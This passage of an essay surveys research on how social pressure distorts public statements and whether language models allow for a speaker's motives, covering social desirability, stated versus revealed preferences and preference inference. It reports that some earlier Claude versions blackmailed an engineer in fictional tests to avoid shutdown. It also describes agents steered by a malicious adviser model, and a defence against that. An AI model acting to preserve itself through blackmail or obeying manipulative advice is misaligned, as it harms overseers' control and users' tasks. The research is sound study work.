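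Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Braghieri couldn't observe private opinions, so he measured how well students' answers predicted facts about them, such as their political party. He also used a decision with real money. Before anyone mentioned an audience, students in the last wave said how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a group that campaigns for including transgender women in women's sports. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that public answers were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones.

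Given one Democrat and one other student picked at random, Braghieri's method would correctly identify the Democrat about 82% of the time from their private answers to sensitive questions, and about 75% of the time from their public answers. For distinguishing a donor from a student who gave nothing, based on their views on transgender athletes, the figures are 83% and 73%. Blind guessing would be right 50% of the time. So an average shift of less than a third of a point can come with a substantial loss of information, because students differ in how much they change their answers.

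Independent and Republican students changed their answers the most. Democrats may have changed less because many had already chosen the most acceptable answer, but Braghieri checked this and found it unlikely to fully explain the difference. In the draft, the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as wide in private as in public. A model trained to treat the public answers as students' real opinions would therefore overestimate how much students agree with each other.

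The audience also changed what students wrote in their own words. In the draft, Braghieri asked students whether it was acceptable to disrupt talks by controversial speakers. Those who expected an audience were more likely to defend the disruptions and less likely to discuss freedom of speech. The essays relate more closely to Kuran's point about arguments than ratings do, because the public essays contained different reasons as well as different conclusions.

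### What other students made of the answers

In the published study, Braghieri then asked 656 other students to interpret these answers. Those who got no reminder about social image tended to take their peers' public statements as sincere. But when he showed students the public answers and asked them to predict the private ones, they overestimated how much their peers had distorted their views.

An earlier group of students did better at this task. In 2020, Braghieri gave them two worked examples, each pairing a set of public answers with the average private answer. They predicted the average shift fairly well, and he thinks the examples are probably the reason. If he is right, a warning that people may be posturing is much less useful than data on how much they do it.

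Even with the examples, the students were wrong about who had changed their answers. Most did not identify political affiliation as the factor that mattered, and many wrongly expected white and male students to shift more than others. They also treated public agreement with certain views as much stronger evidence of a student's politics than it was.

*Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* describes two online discussion experiments in which listeners were more skilful. Observers tried to infer the distribution of private opinions among possible speakers. They were relatively good at allowing for people who said the acceptable thing or kept quiet, and they were most accurate when the social incentives were strongest, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps strong pressure is easier to notice than mild pressure. Braghieri's students faced fairly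 mild pressure, since some strangers at their university might read their answers. Their position was closer to that of a survey respondent or a paid rater than to that of someone facing a hostile crowd.

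## Whether language models allow for a speaker's motives

A language model that reads the mayoral candidate's pledge is in much the same position as Braghieri's students, who tended to take public statements as sincere unless reminded of social image. Whether it makes the same mistake depends on which ability one tests, and success on one test is weak evidence of success on another. A model might be able to explain, when asked, that the candidate wanted tenants' votes, but still argue for rent caps by default because developers trained it on thousands of speeches in favour of them. It might also depart from the values it states when a user puts it in charge of a rental agency.

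### What next-word training rewards

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, give the quantity that pretraining minimises:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i} \log_2 P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

The loss is measured in bits. A token adds one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and two bits if the model gave it one quarter.

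Suppose a corpus contains 100 speeches by candidates to audiences of tenants, and 85 of the candidates pledge a rent cap. A model minimizes its average loss on this point, at about 0.61 bits, by assigning a pledge a probability of 85%. The loss doesn't depend on whether the candidates meant it, so the model would learn the same thing from the same speeches if half of the 85 were pretending.

But the corpus may also contain documents about whether mayors kept their pledges. Suppose 70% of the mayors who pledged a rent cap enacted one. To predict the words after "she had promised tenants a cap, and once in office she", the model has to learn that such pledges are kept about 70% of the time. Training on a leaked memo, or on a column about why candidates court tenants, would similarly reward the model for connecting the pledge with a motive.

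Next-word training can teach a model to discount a statement only where the text also shows the speaker's motive or later conduct. Such text is common for politicians' statements but rare for five-star hotel reviews. A model may apply what it learned about politicians to hotel guests, but the training objective alone doesn't determine whether it will.

### Judging a recommendation by who makes it

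*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of whether models can take motives into account. In its first experiment, two copies of a model estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained. The second copy then saw a number from the first and could revise its guess. The number was sometimes advice and sometimes the first copy's real answer, which the second had "spied".

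GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards another player's answer when they had spied on it than when the player gave it as advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed. Step-by-step reasoning made the models more suggestible. In three of four cases, they then moved over 60% of the way to the other player's number. People move about 34% of the way for advice and 37% for a spied answer.

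The second experiment compared models with a formula for how far to trust a recommendation. It resembles the Bayesian correction for the hotel reviews, but it allows for speakers who care partly about the listener and partly about themselves:

$$\text{speaker's payoff} = \lambda \times \text{listener's gain} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{speaker's own gain}$$

Here λ is 1 for a purely altruistic speaker and 0 for a purely selfish one. Speakers tend to say whatever raises this payoff, and the listener infers from what they said how good the product probably is.

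Suppose somebody recommends a hotel that is equally likely to be good or bad. A stay is worth 1 to the listener if the hotel is good and −1 if it is bad. A speaker on commission gains 1 from a booking. If speakers pursue their payoff fairly reliably (a setting of 2 in the formula's measure of this), a recommendation makes the hotel good with these probabilities:

| Who recommends the hotel | No commission | Commission |
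|---|---|---|
| A friend (λ = 0.8) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| A stranger (λ = 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The commission barely affects what the friend's word is worth, but it removes most of the little information that the stranger's word carried.

Wu and colleagues gave models scenarios about finance, property and medicine, in which four characters of varying closeness to the listener each had one of four incentives. In separate conversations, a model rated how trustworthy each speaker was, how much the speaker stood to gain, and how good the recommended option was. The researchers put the first two ratings into the formula and checked whether the result matched the third. They repeated this with 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, after removing the brand names.

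| Model | Match with the formula in written scenarios | In sponsored videos | In sponsored videos, with a reminder about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

These figures are correlations, and the ranges cover four ways of asking. The reminder was a sentence telling the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. It improved all twelve correlations, eight of them statistically significantly, but they remained far below those for the written scenarios. Transcript length seems to be part of the problem. In one condition with the reminder, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero for the longest quarter.

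Models built to reason at length did worse than ordinary ones even in the written scenarios. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it was the listener, but −0.14 when it advised a user who had received the recommendation.

The figures for the videos could be low even if the models didn't believe the adverts. Every channel was paid, whereas some speakers in the written scenarios had nothing to gain, and correlations tend to fall when incentives vary less. A transcript also contains details about the product that a sensible listener would use but the formula ignores. Finally, a correlation measures the pattern of a model's discounts, not their size. A model that discounted every sponsor twice as heavily as it should could still score 1, so the figures might not show it if the reminder led models to overcorrect, as Braghieri's students did.

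### Agents that follow bad advice

All of these models were available by early 2025. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, as agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents had to find a safe download among real malware sites, choose the best deal from listings that included a real scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security hole. At each step, GPT-5 sent the agent a suggestion. The researchers had told GPT-5 either to help or to mislead, and the agent didn't know which.

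The agents completed about 71% of the tasks without advice, 91% with helpful advice, and about 31% with malicious advice. When the researchers asked the same models to rate the suggested actions from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal), the malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and the helpful ones 0.54. The agents could usually tell good advice from bad, but they didn't use that ability until asked. Robinson and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback has made models too trusting, though they did not test this.

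Warning the agents that a suggestion might be manipulative recovered 18 of the 41 lost points. A more elaborate remedy, which the researchers call a vigilance harness, recovered 36. In the harness, a model rates the suggested action without seeing the adviser's argument, and separately chooses an action without any advice. The adviser's trust score starts at 0.5 and changes with the ratings. The agent follows the advice instead of its own choice only if that score exceeds an estimate of the agent's competence.

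In a task with a single decision, an agent with a competence of 0.7 would switch to the adviser's choice only if it rated that choice above about 0.89, which is a high bar given that even helpful suggestions averaged just 0.54. On the reported averages, agents with the harness completed about 67% of tasks under malicious advice and 74% under helpful advice, close to the 71% they managed alone. The harness protects the agent mostly by making it ignore its adviser. The study used only 24 tasks, so these percentages are rough.

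A model that can recognise politeness in a review won't necessarily allow for it when picking a hotel. The developer of a hotel recommender may have to add a separate step to check whether the reviewer was being polite.

### A charitable default

Models also seem unlikely to attribute bad motives to people unless the text supplies one. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a story about an insurance employee who learns that his colleagues have misled customers and either keeps quiet or reports them. In an earlier study, 201 people read the story and wrote why they thought he acted as he did. Across the story's four versions, between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers included a hostile motive such as revenge, compared with at most 1% of completions from Google's Gemma 4 12B. When the researchers added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge,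 Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

The employee is fictional, so the human answers are not necessarily right. But the result fits the argument about next-word training, since the model readily made the connection once the text stated the motive. A model would probably recognise that the hotel guest was being polite if the dataset recorded that the owner had asked for a kind review.

### Whether a model adopts the values it reads

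Whether a model absorbs what a speaker says need not depend on whether it recognizes his motive. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what models learn from a record of someone's choices. Suppose a user keeps choosing an assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that corrects past errors and speaks casually. Either the value or the style could explain this. The researchers then swapped the styles and asked the model to predict whether the user would choose a casual assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that corrects errors.

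Nine models followed the value 30% of the time and the style the other 70%. Showing them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Explicitly telling them to follow the value raised the figure to 33%, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%.

This could matter for public statements, where style and professed values tend to go together. A model that learned from cement companies' climate promises might write like a responsible company without giving emissions any more weight. But the benchmark is a deliberate worst case. The first set of choices gives no evidence that the value is the better explanation, so a model that relies on style has not exactly made an error. People never took the same test, because the validation studies told them the user's values outright. Models also did well once the researchers told them which values were involved. The examples were in the prompt,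 so the benchmark doesn't show what training on such choices would do.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained on text about values. In fictional tests, earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated stories about AI systems behaving admirably, along with documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories weren't designed around the tests. Training on this material cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

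Giving a model reasons for good conduct reduced misbehaviour more than giving it examples alone. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

Text that states values can change what a model does, but a model trained on campaign speeches wouldn't necessarily come to support rent caps. Anthropic's documents described the character that the model was going to play, agreed with one another, and often explained why the character acted as it did, while a campaign speech describes what somebody else says she wants.

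Two of Kutasov and colleagues' findings suggest that models keep track of whose values a text describes. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After the training on documents, models also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn that a named character holds a value without fully adopting it. So the candidate's pledge may mainly teach a model about the candidate. Text without a clear speaker, such as thousands of unsigned pages praising the same policy, might have more effect on the model's defaults.

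Lerner and Yvon measured how well ten models predict real political speech from party manifestos and parliamentary debates. Their figures for the base version of Llama 3.1-70B on four Portuguese parties show the pattern. A lower number means that the model predicted the text better.

| Party | Manifestos (bits per text) | Parliamentary debates (bits per text) |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist Party | 117 | 521 |
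| Livre | 122 | 598 |
| Social Democratic Party | 126 | 556 |
| Chega (far right) | 141 | 592 |

Figures are comparable only within a column, because the researchers matched text lengths within each dataset but not between datasets. Across ten languages, the models predicted the manifestos of social democratic parties best and those of nationalist and radical-right parties worst. Further training to follow instructions hardly changed this pattern.

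These figures show which party's public language a model predicts best, but not whose values, if any, it has adopted. A model may predict a slogan perfectly because its training data included many articles mocking it. How predictable a party is depends on setting as well as ideology. Of these four parties, Livre is the second easiest to predict in manifestos and the hardest in parliament.

### Models that give the acceptable answer

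Models' own answers to sensitive questions also lean towards what is socially desirable. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer questions from the American National Election Studies as 5,441 simulated respondents, each with a set age, race, party and other traits. They measured how much more the models' answers leaned this way than real respondents' answers did, on a scale from −1 to 1. On a question with separate options, a gap of 0.2 means that 20 percentage points more of the answers went to the desirable one. The average gaps were 0.22 for Llama 3.1-8B, 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.12 for Llama 3.1-70B.

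The real respondents may have been posturing too, in which case the models were exaggerating answers that people had already adjusted for an interviewer.

Chapala and colleagues then tried remedies that survey researchers use on people. Asking in the third person ("how would this respondent assess...") and using more neutral wording narrowed the average gap for the two models with the largest gaps, although not on every question. Promising that nobody would judge the answers did not reliably narrow the gap, and it widened the gap for GPT-4.1-mini. Such a promise should reassure a person who fears judgement, so this result is weak evidence against the idea that models give desirable answers for the same reason people do. The cause is hard to identify because, on every question with a desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so a political lean in the models would produce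 much the same gap.

Vignettes, another standard remedy, fail more clearly. These short descriptions of a person or situation vary several details at once, which hides the detail the researcher cares about, so people answer more candidly. In one task from *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), respondents imagined they were landlords and rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise similar men. The six instruction-tuned models, which had further training to follow instructions, rated trans women about the same as the men or up to 0.15 points higher.

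The models still showed prejudice. On questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, they tended to guess the stereotypical answer, and when they continued the opening of a Wikipedia article, they wrote more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger the careful behaviour that models learn after pretraining. Their figures partly support this. Llama 3.1-70B rated trans women 0.18 points lower before instruction tuning and 0.05 points higher after it, but Mistral's model already rated them 0.17 points higher before tuning.

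All this evidence compares one kind of output with another, but Wu and Shi also looked inside a model. They trained a probe, a simple formula computed from a network's internal activity, to detect four motives in short texts. They then applied it while Gemma 4 12B rated a doctor who had reported a colleague's fraud. A score of 1 matches texts that state the motive outright, and 0 matches texts that state its opposite.

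| Motive, when the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic | Internal reading | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The model reported far more virtue than the probe detected, but it did not seem to be hiding any malice, since both measures found almost none. The probe can detect only what it was trained to find, and the internal result may not hold for other models because it comes from a single, fairly small one.

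### Stated and revealed preferences in models

Researchers have borrowed the distinction between stated and revealed preferences to ask whether models act on the values they profess. The answer depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models stated their preferences by comparing the values in pairs, and revealed them by choosing what to do in 3,000 written dilemmas.

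When a model had to pick a side every time, its ranking from the abstract comparisons often disagreed with its ranking from the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1-405B, the correlation between the two was about 0.2. When the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and those answers were left out of the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed the same answers as well, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

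An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in the model. Suppose a model has firm priorities in four out of ten comparisons and always acts on them, but picks at random in the other six. If it must always choose, its stated preferences and its actions will agree about seven times out of ten. If it can answer "depends" when asked in the abstract, only the four firm comparisons are counted, and they all agree. If it can also answer "depends" in the dilemmas and does so in nearly all of them, only one or two unusual choices are counted, and the agreement rate could be high or low.

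*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling hypothetical choices revealed preferences. An earlier study by Gu, Wang and Han compared a model's general view on sacrificing one life to save five with its answer when told that it controlled the trolley, and the paper criticises this comparison because both responses are hypothetical. The same objection applies to the dilemmas that Mahajan and colleagues used. In the experiments for *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models had to do the tasks they chose.

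One result looks much like posturing. Given two questions to choose from, the models tended to avoid the one whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Using the Bradley–Terry formula, the researchers estimated that a model would choose a question with a high risk of an unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar question with no such risk. The figure is approximate because the models labelled the questions and agreed with one another only moderately. It is also unclear from this result whether models avoid these questions because people do, because raters disliked blunt answers, or because such questions are harder to answer well.

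### Separating human posturing from other causes

Models that say one thing and do another may have learned this from people, but the gap has other possible sources. Researchers can widen or close it by changing which answers they permit. Developers also train models to avoid prejudiced remarks, which could produce acceptable answers even if every person in the pretraining data had been candid. Training may also cover conversation better than action. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this was largely why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail, since nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools.

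To show that people's posturing is the cause, researchers would have to vary the posturing and hold the rest of the training fixed. None of the studies discussed here trained matched models on public and private statements by the same people. Researchers could do this with data like that from the freelance marketplace Filippas and co-authors studied, where the same employers rated the same jobs both publicly and in confidence. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on the public ratings and another on the confidential answers, then ask both to recommend freelancers. The training data would differ where dissatisfied employers gave high ratings in public. If the first copy recommended more freelancers whom employers privately didn't want back, the audience would be the most likely reason. Researchers could train a third copy on the public ratings, with a note about who could see each one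 and a sample of the confidential answers, to test whether a model can learn to allow for employers' motives on its own.

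## Whether distortion can be told apart from preference

In that experiment, the third copy of the model would need the confidential answers because public ratings alone are not enough to determine how much to discount them.

### Two explanations of the same reviews

In the earlier example of 1,000 hotel stays, guests whom the owner asked in person posted 845 five-star reviews, 665 after good stays and 180 after bad ones. A dataset would show only the total, which would be the same if 845 guests had enjoyed their stay and everyone had rated honestly.

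Let μ be the share of stays that were good, u the share of satisfied guests who post five stars, and v the share of dissatisfied guests who do. Then:

$$\text{five-star share} = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Three different sets of values give the same five-star share of 0.845: inflated ratings (μ = 0.70, u = 0.95, v = 0.60), honest ratings (μ = 0.845, u = 1, v = 0), and ratings of a hotel where only half the stays were good (μ = 0.50, u = 1, v = 0.69). With a million reviews, we could measure the five-star share to within a tenth of a percentage point, but one equation still can't determine three unknowns. The Bayesian correction described earlier worked only because the example supplied u and v.

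Watching someone make many choices doesn't necessarily help to tell distortion from preference. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for a person who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of them at a fixed rate. They prove that this person's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of someone who perceives accurately in a world where the options really are as good as the first person thinks. In simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices per user told the two apart half the time, no better than guessing. The parallel with the hotel guest is only mathematical, because these users misperceive their own experience rather than flatter anyone.

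### Wants and the rules that turn them into behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann had already shown in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the problem goes beyond reviews. They explain a person's behaviour by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any behaviour can be matched with any reward function, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. So everything the mayoral candidate says and does is compatible with wanting a rent cap, opposing one, or not caring.

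The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and found that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The candidate wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs.
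- She wants to avoid those actions, and always does what she wants least.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each of the candidate's biases is, so it is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Simplicity can't even distinguish a candidate who wants a cap and pursues it sensibly from one who hates caps and always does what least serves her aims, because the programs describing them differ by only two minus signs.

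Nobody would take the backwards candidate seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people reject her by relying on what they call normative assumptions, such as that people mostly try to get what they want. Observation alone, they argue, cannot supply these assumptions. They add that people must share many of them, because people often agree about when others are being irrational.

The theorem still holds, and researchers have since mostly studied which assumptions are enough to tell distortion from preference. Language models have probably made this easier in practice since 2017, because human writing is full of judgements about other people's motives, and a model can learn the assumptions behind them. It can also learn the mistakes in them, such as the wrong guesses that the students in Braghieri's study made about who was posturing.

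### Evidence that breaks the tie

Private answers from a comparable group could settle the hotel example. Suppose a booking platform picks 200 of the 1,000 guests at random and asks them in confidence whether they had a good stay. About 140 should say yes if the public ratings are inflated, and about 169 if they are honest. The margin of error is around six percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two apart. By matching the private answers to the same guests' public reviews, the platform could also estimate u and v. About 36 of the 60 dissatisfied guests would have posted five stars, but with so few people, that 60% could be off by 12 points. This assumes that guests trust the promise of confidentiality. If they don't, a list experiment could still estimate how many were dissatisfied.

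A costly choice made later would be better evidence of whether the cement company meant its promise. Suppose half the companies that promise to halve their emissions mean it, and each can later buy equipment that cuts emissions but never pays for itself. If 60% of the sincere companies and 10% of the others buy it, a purchase raises the probability that a company was sincere from 50% to 86%, and declining lowers it to 31%. But if a regulator offers buyers relief from a stricter rule, half of the insincere companies might buy the equipment too, and a purchase would then raise the probability only to 55%.

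A researcher could compare what the candidate says to different audiences. Suppose she rates her support for rent caps at 9 out of 10 in front of tenants and at 3 in front of landlords a day later. If she hasn't changed her mind, the audiences explain the six-point difference. Her private view could be 6, with each audience moving her answer by three points, or it could be 4, with the tenants raising her answer by five and the landlords lowering it by one. To choose between these, the researcher needs her answer in front of an audience that has no influence on it, or whose influence is known.

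*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves a similar result for reward models. If settings differ only in irrelevant features, and the relevant features determine the reward in the same way everywhere, then under some further conditions a learner can separate the relevant features from the rest. It can recover them only up to an invertible transformation, which may shift, stretch or reverse the scale. Varying the audience could therefore isolate the part of the candidate's answer that reflects her own view, without showing which number means that she is neutral.

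None of this evidence refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, because each kind depends on an added assumption, such as that guests are candid in private or that companies don't waste money. The evidence is still worth collecting because these assumptions are easier to check than a direct guess about someone's motives.

A system could also test users by controlling the outcomes they see. Biechy and colleagues simulated users with confirmation bias, who tend to overlook bad results from an option they already believe in. When the system made one option fail repeatedly, unbiased users abandoned it while biased users kept choosing it, so 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell them apart fairly reliably. The test cannot detect some fixed distortions, however. Biechy and colleagues say that developers should never fabricate outcomes for real users, and that even 16 failures in a row would drive many people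 away.

### The cost of a wrong correction

A platform without private answers has to guess how often dissatisfied guests post five stars. Suppose it knows that 95% of satisfied guests do. Rearranging the formula gives its estimate of the share of good stays:

$$\mu = \frac{0.845 - v}{0.95 - v}$$

| Assumed share of dissatisfied guests who post five stars (%) | Estimated share of good stays (%) |
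|---|---|
| 50 | 77 |
| 60 (correct) | 70 |
| 70 | 58 |
| 80 | 30 |

Taking the reviews literally gives an estimate of 84.5%, which is 14.5 points too high. Correcting them is more accurate if the platform's guess is between about 27% and 71%, so a rough guess is often good enough. Above that range the error grows quickly, because the formula divides by the difference between the two groups of guests, which becomes very small.

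A correct guess about the distortion can also become outdated, as the inflation of marketplace ratings showed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring preferences from imperfect behaviour assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, faces the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed which errors its standard models of behaviour can tolerate. A model that assumes people always take the best action tolerates no errors, but one that assumes they choose better actions more often, much as in the Bradley–Terry formula, still identifies the best course of action if the action the person takes most often in every situation is the best one.

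Courtesy can break that condition. Suppose a dissatisfied guest's best action is to rate the hotel honestly, and 70% of dissatisfied guests do so when a website asks a week later. The method can tolerate the other 30%. But if 60% of dissatisfied guests post five stars when the owner asks in person, the method would classify dissatisfied guests as having liked the hotel.

Neither model is robust to a wrong assumption about how heavily people discount the future. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that however close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the real one. They had presumed in 2023 that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct result. The mismatch they found is a worst case, and they suggest that developers might avoid it by ruling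 out some reward functions in advance.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more encouraging about people who are slightly mistaken about their goal, but whose behaviour still fits a reward function close to the true one. What a system learns from them works in new settings about as well as their own behaviour would. This is less reassuring for the polite guest, because a recommender that matched his behaviour would go on giving loud hotels five stars.

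Training can also magnify a small error. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the learned score combines what people really find acceptable with an irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to reward. Suppose 80% of guests like a quiet hotel, and 60% like a noisier one with a charming owner. If charm counts as 0 for the quiet hotel and 1 for the noisier one, a score that gives the percentages a weight of 0.8 and charm a weight of 0.2 ranks the noisier hotel higher, at 0.68 to 0.64.

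A model that starts by recommending each hotel half the time satisfies 70% of guests. Standard reinforcement learning multiplies each option's probability by e^(score/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger training. If λ is 0.1, the model recommends the charming hotel 60% of the time and satisfies 68% of guests. If λ is 0.01, it recommends the charming hotel 98% of the time and satisfies only 60%.

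### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

If a developer can't tell whether people are speaking plainly, it helps to know which mistake is worse. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a robot that takes people's actions literally with one that assumes they are trying to teach it.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk on a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. If it is, a person who isn't teaching uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass. Suppose both possibilities were equally likely at the start. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, then assigns a two-thirds probability to the grass being off limits. A robot that assumes the person is teaching assigns certainty to it, and is overconfident if the person was just going for a walk.

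Milli and Dragan prove that, when a human and a robot share a payoff, wrongly assuming that the person is teaching is at least as bad as wrongly taking a teacher literally. When the person isn't teaching, a robot that takes them literally is already responding in the best possible way, so a robot that assumes teaching can't do better. If the person then starts teaching the literal robot, the shared payoff stays the same or rises, so it is still at least as high as when a robot wrongly assumes teaching.

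They also tested both robots on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. The literal robot was more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that about 30% of those people behaved more like people who weren't teaching.

This result favours literal reading when people want the system to understand them, as the guest does when he tells his booking assistant that he needs quiet. It doesn't settle how to treat strategic speakers, because the proof relies on the fact that the person's change of behaviour helps the robot, whereas exaggeration usually harms the listener. In the repair fund example, subtracting 0.05 from an honest report is exactly as bad for the mayor as taking an exaggerated one literally.

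Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want, and this finding does apply to strategic speakers. If a platform chose the correction that best predicted its reviews, it could therefore estimate less accurately which guests enjoyed their stay.

### Opponents who hide their aims

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker breaking into a computer network while a defender tries to work out what the attacker wants, such as payment details or control of a machine. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the attacker has an incentive to disguise its target.

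The defender can't simply apply Bayes' rule, because it doesn't know how an attacker with a given target would behave. Zhang and colleagues instead compute a defence that limits the damage whatever strategy the attacker uses. In simulations on small networks, attackers gained less against this defence than against one that inferred their aims from past attacks and treated the inference as fixed. Zhang and colleagues believe this is because an attacker must eventually stop deceiving and go after its real target.

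That reasoning applies to the cement company, which eventually has to build cleaner kilns or miss its target, but not to the hotel guest. He got the goodwill he wanted from the owner as soon as he posted his review, and he never has to do anything that would reveal how he slept. The candidate is somewhere in between, and her interests aren't completely opposed to the tenants', since she needs their votes again.

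### Accurate enough to act on

A system often doesn't need to know exactly what people want. Consider three hotels, with guests who behave as in the earlier examples:

| Hotel | Who asks for the review | Good stays (%) | Five-star reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The owner, in person | 70 | 84.5 |
| B | The owner, in person | 50 | 77.5 |
| C | A website, later | 70 | 75.5 |

A recommender choosing between hotels A and B can take the reviews literally, because the inflation doesn't change which of the two is rated higher. It needs to correct for the inflation only if C is also an option, since C is as good as A but has the lowest rating of the three.

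Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, formalise this idea as strategic identifiability, which requires only that a system acting on its estimate of someone's preferences do nearly as well as one that knew the real preferences. In one example, rangers choose how to patrol a reserve, and poachers respond. They prove that in some games, rangers who always patrol the same way can never learn enough to choose a good patrol, however many of the poachers' moves they record. If the rangers vary their patrols, their expected loss roughly halves each time the number of observations quadruples, and no method can improve much on that rate.

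A regulator could learn the cement company's motive in the same way. Suppose the company cuts its emissions by 20% when charged €60 a tonne. It might do this because it cares about clean air or just to save money. If the charge fell to €30, a company that cared would keep most of the cuts, while one that only wanted to save money would reverse them. The regulator needs to know the motive only if it might lower the charge, and in that case it could try the lower charge for a year.

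But Bergerault and colleagues assume that the poachers respond to each patrol without trying to mislead the rangers about what they want. A cement company that knew about the trial might keep its emissions down that year to make the lower charge permanent.

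## What people do once their statements steer a model

A cement company that keeps its emissions low during a regulator's trial is responding to how the regulator will use the data. People do much the same with software that learns from them.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to study this and analysed how 657 people used it. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. For the next five minutes, the player chose songs for both groups at random from the same pool. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second group 6.4.

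Cen and colleagues also told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They also clicked more on the player's other controls, which the instructions never mentioned, so they were probably not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. One result fits less well, because information about the algorithm didn't affect these people noticeably more than the others, even though they had more reason to care how it worked.

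In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they do this on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like so that they won't get too many similar ones, and some keep separate accounts for different moods.

Most of these people want the algorithm to understand them, so they aren't lying to it. But a developer who compared the two groups' data would wrongly conclude that the first group had stronger opinions about music. Keeping the algorithm secret wouldn't prevent this, because participants responded to their beliefs about an algorithm that wasn't choosing their songs.

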